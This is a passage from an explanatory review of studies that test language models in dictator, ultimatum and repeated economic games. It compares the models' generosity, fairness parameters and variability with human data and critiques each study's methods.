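Matching the six human percentages this way only fits known data, and the fit is not very close. None of the three personas should change its choice between the first two rows of the table, so no mixture of them can produce different percentages there. With Llama's shares, about 51% of agents should take option 1 in both rows, compared with 27% and 67% of people. That is close to the average of the two human percentages, but it misses the response to being overtaken, which Charness and Rabin added a second weight to capture.

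The shares also don't measure how many people are fair-minded. A "fair" agent in this mixture would destroy 1,000 points to remove a gap. Nobody did that, so the share of such agents is at or near zero, but about half of the Swiss voters in the survey by Fehr and colleagues counted as inequality-averse under a milder definition. None of the three personas represents a person who gives moderate weight to several things.

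Horton and colleagues tested whether the mixtures predict behaviour in games not used in the fitting. They used Charness and Rabin's two-stage games, in which person A either takes a given split or lets person B choose between two others. For each model, they drew 100 agents in the fitted shares and had each play every game five times in both roles. The average squared error was 0.094, compared with 0.182 for agents without personas.

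That is a clear improvement, but taking square roots shows that the typical miss is still about 31 percentage points, down from 43. Agents without personas are also a weak baseline. Suppose 60% of people choose option 1. A model that always chooses option 2 has a squared error of 0.36, and one that always chooses option 1 has an error of 0.16. Guessing 50% every time has an error of only 0.01 and requires no knowledge of people. Part of the mixture's advantage may therefore come from the variation in its answers. Comparing it with that guess, or with three lines of ordinary code that implement the three types, would show how much the language model contributes.

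The code would do about as well as a language model in these games, because anyone can work out what a purely selfish agent does with two pairs of numbers. A model could be more useful where the payoffs are described in words and it is less obvious what a fair-minded or selfish person would do. Horton and colleagues recommend simulations mainly for trying out ideas, and say the results still need to be checked with people.

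### Eight models and their stated reasons

Researchers can also use these choices to estimate a model's preferences without telling it what to care about. Leng and Yuan (2023), in *Do LLM Agents Exhibit Social Behavior?*, did this with two GPT models, four of Meta's Llama models and two Mistral models. They let each payoff be 0, 200, 400 or 600 points and presented every pair of different splits five times, for 1,200 choices per model.

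They then used a regression to estimate how far each of four motives explained the choices: self-interest (a higher payoff for oneself), competition (a bigger advantage over the other player), a smaller gap, and a larger total. In a choice between 400 / 400 and 600 / 0, self-interest and competition favour the second option, and the other two motives favour the first. A purely selfish model would have a weight of about 1 on self-interest and about 0 on the other three.

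Most models put less than full weight on self-interest and some weight on the total payoff. They put almost no weight on competition. Only a few, such as Llama 2 70B and Mixtral 8x7B, showed a strong dislike of unequal payoffs, with weights of about 0.4 to 0.5. Larger or newer GPT and Mistral models were less selfish than smaller or older ones, but larger or newer Llama models were more selfish. More capable models therefore don't seem to show more concern for others in general, at least among these eight, which are all old now.

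The regression includes only which option each motive favours, not by how much. Giving up 200 points to give someone 400 counts the same as giving up 200 to give them 600, so the weights can't be turned into a rho or a sigma. Leng and Yuan also had no human sample for the same set of choices. But one of their checks suggests that the models differ from people. They told the models that 100 points were worth anything from one cent to 10,000 dollars, and the models' choices changed little, whereas people in ultimatum games offer a smaller share when the sum is larger.

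Telling a model that it and the other player belonged to the same group had more effect. The group could be based on something as trivial as a shared taste in painters. GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B then put clearly more weight on the total payoff and less on their own, while most of the other models changed little.

Leng and Yuan asked the models to reason step by step, and had another model label each sentence of the reasoning with the value it expressed, such as fairness or self-interest. A program given these labels and the payoffs correctly predicted 98% of GPT-4's choices and 83% of Llama 2 70B's. But the payoffs predict a good deal by themselves, so these figures don't show how much the labels improved the predictions.

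A better comparison holds the payoffs fixed and looks at how a model's stated reasons vary by chance between runs of the same prompt. When the GPT and Llama 3 models mentioned the total welfare of both players, they were about 30 percentage points more likely to choose the option better for the other player. They were less likely to choose it when they mentioned self-interest, by 15 to 25 points in the GPT models.

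Leng and Yuan treat this as a causal effect because, with the prompt held constant, runs differ only by chance, so nothing else could explain both the reason and the choice. That conclusion seems premature, since the model might already be more likely to choose one option when it starts to write, and then mention whatever supports it. A more direct test would be to insert or delete the sentence about welfare at random and let the model continue from there.

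### Are models more averse to inequality than people?

Economists at the Federal Reserve and Stanford found a much stronger dislike of inequality in newer models. In *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) gave ten open-weight models a dictator game in which the recipient could refuse the offer. If the recipient refused, the dictator kept everything, so a selfish dictator would offer nothing. Most models offered close to half, whatever the size of the pot, but Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick offered almost nothing.

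To estimate the Fehr–Schmidt parameters, Cook and colleagues assumed that a model usually picks the offer with the highest utility but sometimes errs, and that it errs less often when the mistake is costly. The chance of offering a share *p* is then

$$P(p) \propto e^{\,v(p)/\lambda}$$

where $v(p)$ is the Fehr–Schmidt utility of the offer and lambda is the amount of noise. Leaving out Gemma 3 and Maverick, their estimates of the penalty for being ahead run from about 1.5 to 3.7. (They call this parameter alpha, but it is the one called beta above.) They put the human figure at about 0.42, and conclude that most of the models are notably more averse to inequality than people are.

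The direction of the difference is plausible, but its size is not, because the offers can't determine alpha, beta and the noise parameter λ at once. The chance of an offer rises with its size up to an equal split, at a rate that depends on (2β − 1)/λ, and falls beyond that at a rate that depends on (1 + 2α)/λ. An agent with a beta of 1.5, an alpha of 1 and noise of 0.3 would therefore make the same pattern of offers as one with a beta of 1, an alpha of 0.25 and noise of 0.15. The offers do show a beta above one half for the models that favour an equal split, which is still higher than the human average.

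A beta of exactly one half means that a chooser who is ahead gives both players' payoffs equal weight, and so cares only about the total. In a game with a fixed pot, such a chooser is indifferent between keeping everything and sharing equally, so even the slightest preference for an equal split would decide the choice. In Horton and colleagues' results, GPT-4o agents told to care only about the total always chose 400 / 400 over 800 / 0, although both add up to 800. The near-equal offers in the Federal Reserve study could therefore come from models that maximise the total and use equality as a tie-break.

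Some of the offers may not reflect a preference about payoffs. Phi 4, a Microsoft model, justified an offer of 40% by citing game theory, "where offers around 40-50% are commonly accepted". That is a reason to be generous in an ultimatum game, but here a refusal would not have reduced the dictator's payoff. Gemma 3 also reasoned as if it needed its offer to be accepted, but concluded that a tiny offer would be enough.

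The role assigned to the models also mattered. Mistral Small 3.1 recommended offering about 1% of the pot when advising "Player A", but offered about 44% when told to be Player A. Llama 4 Scout changed by about as much. Detailed personas had little effect on any model except Gemma 3.

Cook and colleagues then disguised the game as a currency trade. A trader holds a position worth 100,000 dollars and can offer it to an institutional buyer at a discount. If the buyer refuses, the trader keeps the full value. The payoffs have the same structure as before, but the models' offers fell towards zero, and those of the two Llama 4 models reached it. The researchers think the offers fell partly because the models no longer connect the problem with the academic literature on dictator games.

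Nobody tested people on the disguised version, so the results don't show that the models' fairness is shallower than people's. People might well have changed their choices just as much. In the disguised version the trader owns the position from the start, whereas in the original game two players divide a pot, and few human traders would give an institution a discount for nothing.

The researchers also changed the offers by altering the models' internal activity. They measured how a model's activity differed between a prompt describing "a fair and equitable agent" and one describing a "rationally optimizing" agent, then added or subtracted that difference while the model played. Depending on the direction, this moved offers towards half or towards zero. At extreme settings, even Gemma 3 could be moved towards an equal split.

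### Separating preferences from mistakes

In a game with several rounds, a player's contributions can depend on how far ahead they plan as well as how much they care about their partner. Suppose each token a player contributes returns 0.6 tokens to that player and 0.8 to the partner, and the partner copies the player's last contribution. Contributing a token loses the player 0.4 tokens now but brings back 0.8 in the next round. A selfish player who plans ahead contributes in every round except the last, while a player who cares a little about the partner but never looks ahead may contribute nothing.

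Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, tried to estimate the preferences and the mistakes together. They tested three recent models, Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B. Their utility function is

$$U = m\,[(1-a)\,X + a\,Y] - q\,|X-Y| + e\,E$$

where *X* is the agent's own total payoff, *Y* the partner's and *E* an effect on the environment. The letters *m*, *q* and *e* are the weights on money, equality and the environment, and their sizes add up to 1. Altruism, *a*, is the share of the concern for money that goes to the partner. At 0 the agent cares only about its own money, and at one half it counts both players' money equally.

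In the model of mistakes, an agent may discount later rounds, look only one round ahead, choose imprecisely, repeat its last action out of habit, or sometimes choose at random. For any set of preferences and mistakes, a program calculates the probability of each observed choice. If the agent contributed four tokens and the program gave that contribution a 30% chance, the choice counts as 0.3. Multiplying these probabilities gives that set's score, and the researchers combine the scores with mild starting assumptions to find which sets are most plausible.

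The agents played three games: a public goods game, one in which players must contribute enough to avoid a collective loss, and one in which they share a resource that can run out. Each game had up to five rounds and 500 scenarios. The partner followed a fixed rule, which the researchers included in the prompt so the agents didn't have to guess what it would do. The researchers also gave the models 15 sets of one-off choices, many of them between two splits of money, as in Charness and Rabin's experiment.

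Without a persona, all three models had an altruism of about one half in the one-off choices and close to zero in every game. This difference is large enough to reverse a decision. In a one-round version of the public goods example above, an agent that cares only about money contributes if 0.8*a* is more than 0.4(1 − *a*), which means its altruism *a* is above one third. Such an agent would contribute with the altruism measured in the one-off choices, but not with that measured in the games.

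Bad planning can't explain this, because even in the final round, when there was nothing left to plan for, the models earned more for themselves than the one-off choices predicted. A partner that follows a published rule may seem more like a program than a person. The models may also treat anything that looks like a game as something to win. The experiment used only one description of each game, so it can't show how much the wording contributed.

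The weight on equality was close to zero in both settings. This fits the suspicion that the equal splits in the Federal Reserve study result more from a tie-break than from a strong dislike of unequal payoffs, though the two studies used different models. It also fits Horton and colleagues' finding that three of their four models leaned towards the larger total payoff.

With personas, the estimates mostly followed the instructions. Agents told to care only about their own money and not the partner's had an average altruism of 0.05 in the games, and those told to care only about the partner's had 0.93. The estimates reflected smaller differences in the instructions less well. Agents with intended weights on money of one third and one half had almost the same estimates, 0.47 and 0.48. Agents told to care only about the environment had a weight of 0.98 in the collective-loss game but 0.42 in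 the shared-resource game.

Abels and colleagues tested whether these departures were just mistakes. When they fixed the preferences at the instructed values and let only the mistakes vary, they predicted choices in held-back scenarios worse than when they let both vary. Estimates from one game also helped predict choices in another, often better than the instructions did. This is fairly good evidence that the estimates capture something stable, although the researchers concede that the line between a preference and a mistake depends on the formulas they chose.

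No people played the three games, so we don't know whether human altruism would fall as sharply between one-off choices and repeated games. Abels and colleagues point out that researchers trust such tests because they predict what people do when real money is at stake. But the tests poorly predicted how these three models behaved in the games.

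## Giving in the dictator game

In the games that Abels and colleagues used, it was hard to separate generosity from planning because there were later rounds and partners could respond. The dictator game has only one round, and the recipient can't respond. So many people have played it that researchers can compare both the average and the spread of the models' gifts with those of humans.

### A test that rewards common answers

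*A Turing test of whether AI chatbots are behaviorally similar to humans* (Mei, Xie and colleagues, 2024) compared two early versions of ChatGPT with human players on MobLab, a platform for classroom experiments. The human data on economic games came from 88,595 people, mostly college and high school students. In the dictator game, each player chose how to divide 100 dollars with another player. Each chatbot did the same task 30 times, in separate conversations.

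The students gave $25.68 on average. GPT-3.5 gave $35.17, and GPT-4 gave exactly $50 every time.

Mei and colleagues tested whether a chatbot was human-like by drawing one of its choices and one student's choice at random and checking which was more common among students. The chatbot won if its choice was more common and lost if the student's was. They repeated this 10,000 times and compared the chatbot's record with that of a student matched against other students.

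| Player | Won | Tied | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 46% | 21% | 34% |
| GPT-3.5 | 14% | 10% | 75% |
| Another student | 40% | 21% | 40% |

By this test, GPT-4's giving was more humanlike than a real student's, and GPT-3.5 failed badly. But GPT-3.5's average gift was much closer than GPT-4's to the students' average, and its gifts varied, as the students' did.

The test produces this odd result because it rewards common answers. Suppose that 35% of students give nothing, 20% give half, and every other amount is less common. A model that always gives nothing never loses, and one that always gives half loses only to the students who give nothing. A model that copies the students' distribution exactly wins only as often as it loses, so it scores worse than both.

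Mei and colleagues point out that a judge who also knew what the chatbot usually gives would reach a different verdict. About a fifth of the students seem to have given $50, whereas GPT-4 always did, so the odds are about five to one that a gift of $50 came from GPT-4.

They also reasonably defend the chatbot's lack of variety. Thirty replies from one chatbot are more like one person answering 30 times than like 30 people, and one person might well give half every time. GPT-4 could therefore pass for a single fair-minded student, but not for a whole class, in which many students give nothing.

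The researchers also fitted a utility function to each player's choices across all their games. The best fit for both chatbots put equal weight on the two players' payoffs, while the best fit for the students put a weight of 0.6 on their own payoff. Equal weights can't explain GPT-4's even splits in the dictator game, because the total is fixed and every split has the same utility. A second function, which uses the square roots of the payoffs so that each extra dollar counts for less, does predict an equal split.

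### Newer models against the same students

These results are now mainly of historical interest, since both chatbots date from March 2023. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) compared four later models with the same human data, using 100 valid answers from each model for each decision. In the dictator game, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5 7B gave significantly more than the students, but Llama 3.1 8B did not.

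The researchers also applied Mei and colleagues' test to five decisions: the dictator's gift, both roles in the ultimatum game, a contribution to a public good, and a gamble. The table's last column shows how much each player's choices varied, as a share of the possible range.

| Player | Gift compared with students' | Decisions failed, out of five | Average spread of choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | More | 0 | 0.05 |
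| DeepSeek-V3 | More | 1 | 0.03 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | More | 1 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No significant difference | 2 | 0.22 |
| Students | – | – | 0.23 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that more advanced models are capable of human-like behaviour and that less capable ones fall short. The table supports nearly the opposite conclusion for anyone who wants to simulate a population. GPT-4o gave $50 in all 100 dictator games and passed every test. Llama was the only model whose average gift was not significantly different from the students', and its choices were almost as varied as theirs, but it failed most often. (Some of Llama's variety may have been confusion, since it was one of the two smallest models.)

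The results also depended on the answer format and the persona given to the models. When Wang and colleagues had the models pick from a list of 21 options instead of choosing any number, the average choice changed significantly in 11 of the 20 combinations of model and decision. Giving the models a persona, such as a different age or occupation, changed the average choice in about 36% of the comparisons. Results from a single answer format may therefore partly reflect that format.

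### Ten models with random identities

Some researchers hope that personas will restore the missing variety, since different characters might give different amounts. In *Can Machines Think Like Humans*, Ma (2026) tested this idea on GPT-4o and nine open-weight models from the Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Phi-3 families, with 10,000 trials for each.

For every trial, a program drew a new persona at random. Each persona combined nine facts, including age, gender, education, income and occupation, with one of the 16 Myers–Briggs personality types. The program also varied whether the other player was a friend, a stranger the dictator would meet afterwards, or a stranger the dictator would never meet.

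Both players started with the same amount, and the dictator received an extra sum, the stake. If each started with 50 dollars and the stake was 40, giving 20 to the other player left both with 70. In the "give" version, the dictator could give anything from nothing to the full stake. In the "take" version, the dictator could also take money from the other player.

Most models' gifts clustered at nothing and at half the stake. People's gifts cluster there too but are far more spread out. In the human studies that Ma used as a benchmark, 36% of people gave nothing, 17% gave half and 5% gave everything, so over 40% gave some other amount. Llama 3.1 70B had the smoothest distribution of the ten models, but it was still unlike the human one. A model's size did not predict how its gifts were distributed.

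The comparison of distributions is rough because the benchmark pools many experiments, and recipients in a standard dictator game start with nothing. In Ma's version, both players have the same amount before the dictator receives the stake, and people might give less in that situation.

Ma also checked whether the factors that affect people's giving raised or lowered each model's giving. The table shows the results for eight of these factors.

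| Change | Models that responded as people do | Opposite response | No significant response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The players will meet afterwards | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| The dictator may also take money | 7 | 0 | 3 |
| The recipient is a friend | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| The persona has more education | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| The stake is larger | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| The persona is female | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| The persona is married | 1 | 2 | 7 |
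| The persona is older | 0 | 1 | 9 |

The models responded more like people to changes in the situation than to changes in the persona. Most gave more when they would meet the other player and less when they could take from that player, as people do. This is a partial match with human behavior, although Ma describes the models' responses to framing as inconsistent. The persona's age and marital status had almost none of the effects found in people.

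Among the individual models, Llama 3.1 405B did best, with ten matches, and GPT-4o had only two. Ma counts these out of 14 factors, but the highest possible score was 12, because temperature has no human equivalent and human studies disagree about the effect of income. DeepSeek-R1 70B, a reasoning model that Ma added as a check, also scored ten.

Some of the low scores may be due to too little data. Ma discarded every trial in which a model miscalculated the final payoffs, which left only 535 trials for Qwen2.5 7B, which had one match, and 773 for the smallest Phi-3 model, which had none. The discarded trials may also have differed from the rest, because giving nothing makes the arithmetic easier. Neither problem explains GPT-4o's score, since 9,561 of its trials were kept.

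A match also means only that an effect was statistically significant and in the right direction, whatever its size. With several thousand trials, even a tiny effect can be significant, so a model could score well and still be far off on how much more people give to a friend.

### Why human identities did not produce human giving

Ma argues that the models recognise patterns in language without understanding social norms. The experiment doesn't really test this claim, because Llama 3.1 405B also learned from patterns in language and it matched 10 of the 12 human effects.

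Ma's second suggestion seems more plausible for GPT-4o. Its giving did not vary significantly with any personality type or with any demographic fact, except possibly traits that Ma treated only as controls. Developers train models not to stereotype people, and a model that learns to treat men and women alike will not reproduce any real difference in generosity between them. This training can therefore make a model a poor substitute for a sample of people.

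Another possible cause, according to Wang and colleagues, is that people rarely state their own age, ethnicity or gender in the text that models train on, so when a sentence names a group, someone outside the group often wrote it. A model told to be an old man may therefore act the way other people describe old men.

A persona's description also provides little basis for predicting how much an individual will give. Thousands of real women are 43, married, have a degree and work in manufacturing, and some of them would give nothing while others would give half. If the model picks the most likely gift for each persona, gifts will vary too little across the simulated population, even if the model has learned every average difference between groups correctly.

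In a second set of trials, Ma asked the models to predict what a person with the given traits would do, rather than to act as that person. GPT-4o's score rose only from two to four, so difficulty with role-play is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

### Rewording the question

Ma wrote one set of instructions for each version of the game, so a different wording might have produced different gifts. To measure the effect of wording, Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025, *Benevolent Dictators?*) hand-wrote ten neutral versions of a request that the model divide 10 dollars between itself and another participant. They ran each version ten times and tested eight models, including Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4.1 mini and Grok 3 mini.

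Most models usually split the money equally. When they didn't, they were more likely to give away more than half than to keep more than half. Grok, Gemini and Llama 3 70B often gave away most of the money. Qwen2.5 7B was the exception and kept more for itself.

DeepSeek-V3 and Claude stayed close to an equal split whatever the wording. Gemini, Grok and, to a lesser extent, Mixtral were erratic, and Gemini's gifts changed greatly with small differences in phrasing. For example, Gemini gave away far more when the currency was called "BTC" than when it was called "Bitcoin", though the two names mean the same thing. It also became more generous as the amount grew, while people tend to give a smaller share of larger sums.

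Einwiller and colleagues then varied the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message. They tried an empty prompt, three very short ones and four long ones that companies had written for their own chatbots. The short prompts made little difference except to Mixtral. DeepSeek's long prompt made several models markedly more generous, including GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini, and Grok's had a similar effect on those two. Claude's had no significant effect.

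These companies didn't write their prompts to influence a dictator game, but the same model may still give different amounts in a company's chatbot than in a laboratory, where researchers usually use a one-line prompt such as "You are a helpful assistant."

The results showing very generous gifts are less reliable than those showing equal splits, because each model converted its own prose answer into two numbers, the amount kept and the amount given. A model that swapped the numbers could make a selfish division look generous, but a swap would not change an equal split.

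### Helpfulness, familiarity or nothing to lose

The models may be generous because they were trained as assistants. After a chatbot learns to predict text, developers train it further on people's rankings of its answers, and those people may prefer answers that sound considerate. Mei and colleagues found no evidence that OpenAI had trained its models on these games, but a general tendency to put others first could carry over to the games.

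The word "helpful" in the system prompt is probably not responsible, since Einwiller and colleagues found little change when the prompt was "You are an assistant" or was left out. The models' training as assistants is harder to rule out, and it would help explain why some gave away most of the money, which is more than fairness requires. But Qwen had similar training and was more selfish, as were Gemma 3 and Llama 4 Maverick in the Federal Reserve experiment. None of these experiments tested the effect of training directly by comparing the same model before and after it was trained as an assistant.

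Another possibility is that the models have learned an answer from the many published discussions of the game. In *Assessing Large Language Models' ability to predict how humans balance self-interest* (2023), GPT-4 correctly predicted the general pattern of human giving in several versions of the game, so it evidently had some relevant knowledge. Two other chatbots, Bard and Bing, did not predict the pattern. When Cook and colleagues disguised the game as a currency trade, their models' offers fell towards zero. This also fits the explanation, but the disguise changed more than the game's name, so other changes may have caused the drop.

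However, exposure to the human results would not by itself lead a model to give half, because the average in Engel's meta-analysis is 28%. A later study by Capraro, Di Paolo and Pizziol, which Ma describes, found that GPT-4o predicted people would be less selfish than they are. If the models are drawing on published text, they may be following its statements about how people should behave more than its reports of how people behaved.

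The third explanation is that a model loses nothing by giving, because it has no money. Einwiller and colleagues mention a lack of self-interest as one possible reason for the equal splits.

Wang and colleagues suggest stating the usual payment rule in the prompt, but think that removing it would change little. They argue that payment exists to discourage untruthful answers, which are less of a concern with models. In a dictator game, however, the purpose of payment is to make giving cost the player money, so that a gift shows how much someone will sacrifice for another person. A model gives up no money when the payment is hypothetical, so its gift can't show this, however honestly it reports its choice.

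### Paying a model in tokens

Johnson and Obradovich (2023), in *Evidence of behavior consistent with self-interest and altruism*, tried to create real stakes for OpenAI's models by paying them in *tokens*, the units of text that the company charges for. The payoffs were therefore worth real money to anyone who wanted to use the models.

The experiments began with a control task in which each model chose its own payoff from a range and there was no recipient, so a player that wanted tokens should have taken the maximum. In the dictator games that followed, the recipient was another AI agent, the experimenter or a charity. Only the most advanced model usually took the maximum in the control task, and it was also the most generous dictator. It gave more to other AI agents than to the experimenter or the charity.

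The control task is a valuable addition because a model's gifts are not evidence of generosity if it chooses its payoff at random when nobody else is involved. The most advanced model preferred a larger payoff when it was alone and still gave some of it away when there was a recipient, so its gifts were not simply a failure to notice which number was larger.

Whether the model gave anything up is much less clear. Tokens are useful to a customer who wants more text, but a model that answers a single question has no later chance to use them. Its answer would be the same if the researchers promised the tokens and never delivered them. Wang and colleagues quote a reply from another experiment in which a model objected that it could not "accept tokens as payment".

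The experiment can therefore show that a model's choices are consistent with wanting a payoff and with sharing it, but not that sharing was a sacrifice. A stronger version would give an agent a long task and a fixed budget of tokens, then let it pass some of the budget to another agent. Every gift would make the agent more likely to fail at its task. Giving would then at least work against the agent's goal, as leaving Rehm's fishery did, though somebody would still have assigned that goal.

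### What people think a model should give

A model that divides somebody else's money imposes a real cost on its user rather than on itself. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, Niszczota and Antoniou (2026) asked what people consider appropriate in that situation. In September 2025, 1,153 people from a representative British sample rated all 11 ways of dividing £10 in whole pounds. Half of them read that a person had made the decision, and the other half read that the person had delegated it to a language model.

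Participants rated each division on a four-level scale from very socially inappropriate to very socially appropriate, which the researchers scored from −1 to 1. They earned a 50p bonus if their answer to a randomly chosen question was the most common one. This rewarded them for reporting what they thought others considered appropriate, not just their own opinion.

Both groups rated an equal split highest. This may help explain why the models most often gave half, since people think a dictator should give half, £5, although most give less. GPT-4's constant gift of $50 resembles a judgement about what players should give more than a sample of what they do give.

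Participants did, however, judge eight of the 11 divisions less appropriate when they came from a model: those giving the recipient £0 to £7. The difference was larger for divisions that favoured the dictator. They rated even the equal split about 0.2 points lower, equivalent to three in ten people lowering their rating by one level. Since £5 was fair in both cases, some participants may have disliked the idea of delegating the decision.

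Nearly twice as many participants gave their highest rating to handing over the full £10 when a model was deciding as when a person was. They were still a minority, and the average rating for that gift did not differ significantly between the groups. Niszczota and Antoniou also found other differences between the norms for people and models when they studied refusals in the ultimatum game.

These ratings measure what people consider socially appropriate, which may differ from what they want from a model that handles their own money. The researchers draw a comparison with self-driving cars, since people agree that a car should sacrifice its driver to save more lives but would not want to own such a car. Someone could rate £5 as the proper gift and still prefer a model that kept £8 for them. In the Federal Reserve experiment, Mistral Small 3.1 recommended far smaller gifts as an adviser than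 it made as the dictator, which would have suited that person.

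## Ultimatum and trust games: offers, refusals and repayment

A dictator game shows how someone who holds all the money treats another person. It can't show whether they would give up money rather than accept unfair treatment, as people do when they refuse low ultimatum offers. In the Fehr–Schmidt model, the game gives evidence about beta (the dislike of being ahead) but not alpha (the dislike of being behind). A language model could match people on one but not the other, so its dictator-game offers alone don't show whether it behaves as people do.

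### High stakes and a hint to offer little

In *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026) gave ten models the instructions from an experiment that Andersen and colleagues had run in villages in northeast India. The stakes ranged from 20 to 20,000 rupees, the largest worth about 1,600 hours of local wages. The instructions pointed out that a responder who wants money should accept any positive offer, so the smallest offer would earn the proposer most. Andersen and colleagues chose this wording to get low offers, and it seems to have worked. Proposers in the villages offered 19% on average, about half the usual 40%, and offered a smaller share as the stakes rose.

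Polachek and colleagues told the models to answer as if they were human, added a stake of 200,000 rupees, and asked for each decision 150 times. They also wrote a dictator version, in which the other player could not refuse the offer.

| Proposer | Average ultimatum offer | Offered more when the other player could refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 45% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37% | No |
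| GPT-4o | 34% | No |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 28% | Yes, except at the largest stake |
| GPT-4 | 23% | No |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 20% | Yes |
| People | 19% | Not tested |
| Kimi K1.5 | 6% | No |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | Yes |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2% | No |

Opus 4.1 matched the human average almost exactly, but the share it offered rose and fell as the sum grew, while the share people offered fell. Gemini 1.5 Pro was the only model whose share fell steadily, and it offered almost nothing even at the smallest sum. Nearly all the models offered less when the prompt mentioned that they already had 493 rupees, which had made no significant difference to people's offers. Most models offered more when the instruction to respond as a human was repeated at the end of the prompt, which moved some of them further from the human average.

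Half of the models gave more in the dictator game, where the recipient cannot refuse, than in the ultimatum game, where the recipient can. Polachek and colleagues attribute this to weak strategic reasoning. The instructions may also have contributed, because the ultimatum version contains a longer argument for a low offer and suggests that the responder will accept it. People might have reacted in the same way, but none were given the dictator version.

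DeepSeek-R1 gave almost nothing in the dictator game, where the recipient cannot refuse. In the ultimatum game, it most often offered one rupee, but it sometimes offered much more after working out how little it could offer without risking a refusal. Its larger offers therefore seem to reflect caution and hardly any generosity.

### Offers of more than half

Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, used much shorter prompts without the hint. They asked six models how much to offer from pots of $10 to $10,000 and, separately, the lowest share they would accept. The model either played for itself or advised a person, and the other player was either a person or another AI.

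The last column of the table gives a rough estimate of the alpha that would produce each model's average threshold under the Fehr–Schmidt function.

| Model | Average offer | Lowest acceptable share | Equivalent alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | 0.2% | 0.00 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2% | 11.8% | 0.15 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B (distilled) | 33.1% | 16.5% | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1% | 10.0% | 0.12 |
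| Mistral 7B | 62.3% | 46.7% | 7.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9% | 36.3% | 1.3 |

Mistral and the small Llama model offered well over half on average, which neither fairness nor a sensible fear of refusal can easily explain. In Fehr and Schmidt's theory, an inequality-averse proposer offers at most half, and no responder refuses half. Yet the reasons that models gave for very generous offers were mostly about refusal. In one reply, Mistral advised a person to keep 1 dollar out of 10 and give an AI the other 9, so that the person would be more likely to get anything. In the revised version of their paper, Araujo and Uhlig conclude that these offers look altruistic but reflect the risk of refusal.

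If they are right, the offers are self-interested but badly calculated. Araujo and Uhlig didn't run a dictator version with the same wording, which would test this because offers made to avoid refusal should fall sharply once the other player can't refuse. But in Einwiller and colleagues' dictator game, Llama 3 70B often gave away most of the money, so avoiding refusal probably doesn't fully explain the offers from Meta's models.

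The average for Llama 3.3 70B combines two very different behaviours. It gave away nearly everything when playing for itself against another AI, but recommended offering roughly 10% to 25% when advising a person how to divide 10 dollars. In the Federal Reserve experiment, Mistral Small 3.1 was also more generous when playing for itself than when advising a person.

Araujo and Uhlig also estimated how much money each model's offers would lose compared with the best possible offer, and concluded that none of the models maximises its earnings. That seems fair for the models that gave away most of the pot, but the calculation treats any offer below the responder's threshold as a total loss. When GPT-5 mini advised a person playing against an AI, it lost 96% by this measure because its offers were usually below its own average threshold as a responder. That threshold was under 1%, so the offers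 missed it by less than one percentage point. This looks more like a slightly miscalculated attempt to earn as much as possible.

Extreme offers may be less common from the chatbots people actually use. Gu (2026), in *Is AI Becoming More Human?*, repeated the experiment with ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and two Gemini models, and all five offered between 30% and 47%. They offered people 4 to 25 percentage points more than they offered AIs. Gu infers that training has led the models to behave as if they were human. A simpler explanation, at least for the offers, is that the models have learned that people turn down low ones.

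### Turning money down

Four of the six models that Araujo and Uhlig tested would accept less than 17% of the money on average, and GPT-5 mini would accept practically anything. Gu's chatbots accepted smaller shares as the stakes rose, much as people are more reluctant to refuse when more money is involved. But their minimum was 11 to 26 percentage points higher when they acted for a person, so much of their resistance to unfair offers appeared only when a person would have been treated unfairly.

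A model that states a minimum acceptable offer may not refuse a lower one when it receives it. In *When Artificial Minds Negotiate*, Ferraz, Olah and colleagues (2025) offered 17 open-weight models 8 euros out of 40. The models accepted 80% of the time, and 81% of people accepted the same offer in an earlier study. But acceptance varied widely between models, with five accepting every time and one accepting only about 20% of the time. Giving each responder a range of offers would show more, because a model that always accepts 20% of the money might still refuse 5%.

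Most of these agents also had personas, ranging from cooperative to ruthless. As the personas became more selfish, the share of proposers who chose an equal split over an 80:20 one fell from 91% to 17%. Acceptance of the 8 euros changed much less, from 69% with the kindest persona to 92% in the middle and 75% with the most ruthless. Perhaps a ruthless persona gives a model clear guidance about what to offer but not about whether to refuse, since a greedy person would take the money and a vindictive one might not. (Ferraz and colleagues describe the effect of selfishness on human refusals in both directions, so their comparison can't show which the agents should have copied.)

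### Gemma's alpha and beta

Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni (2025), in *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models*, estimated a Fehr–Schmidt alpha of about 0.454 and a beta of about 0.542 for Google's Gemma-7B. In people, alpha is usually larger than beta.

The model divided pots of 2 to 10 units, using whole numbers only. The researchers based alpha on the lowest offer that it accepted more than half the time. This was about 1 unit, the smallest positive offer possible. But a responder who accepts 1 unit out of 10 ends up 8 units behind the proposer, and the formula allows this only if

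$$1 - 8\alpha \ge 0, \quad\text{that is,}\quad \alpha \le 0.125$$

With an alpha of 0.454, accepting would be worth −2.6, so the model would refuse. It would also refuse 2 units out of 10, and it would accept a single unit only from pots of 4 or fewer. The reported alpha therefore can't describe a model that accepts every positive offer. The acceptances only set an upper limit on alpha, which could be zero.

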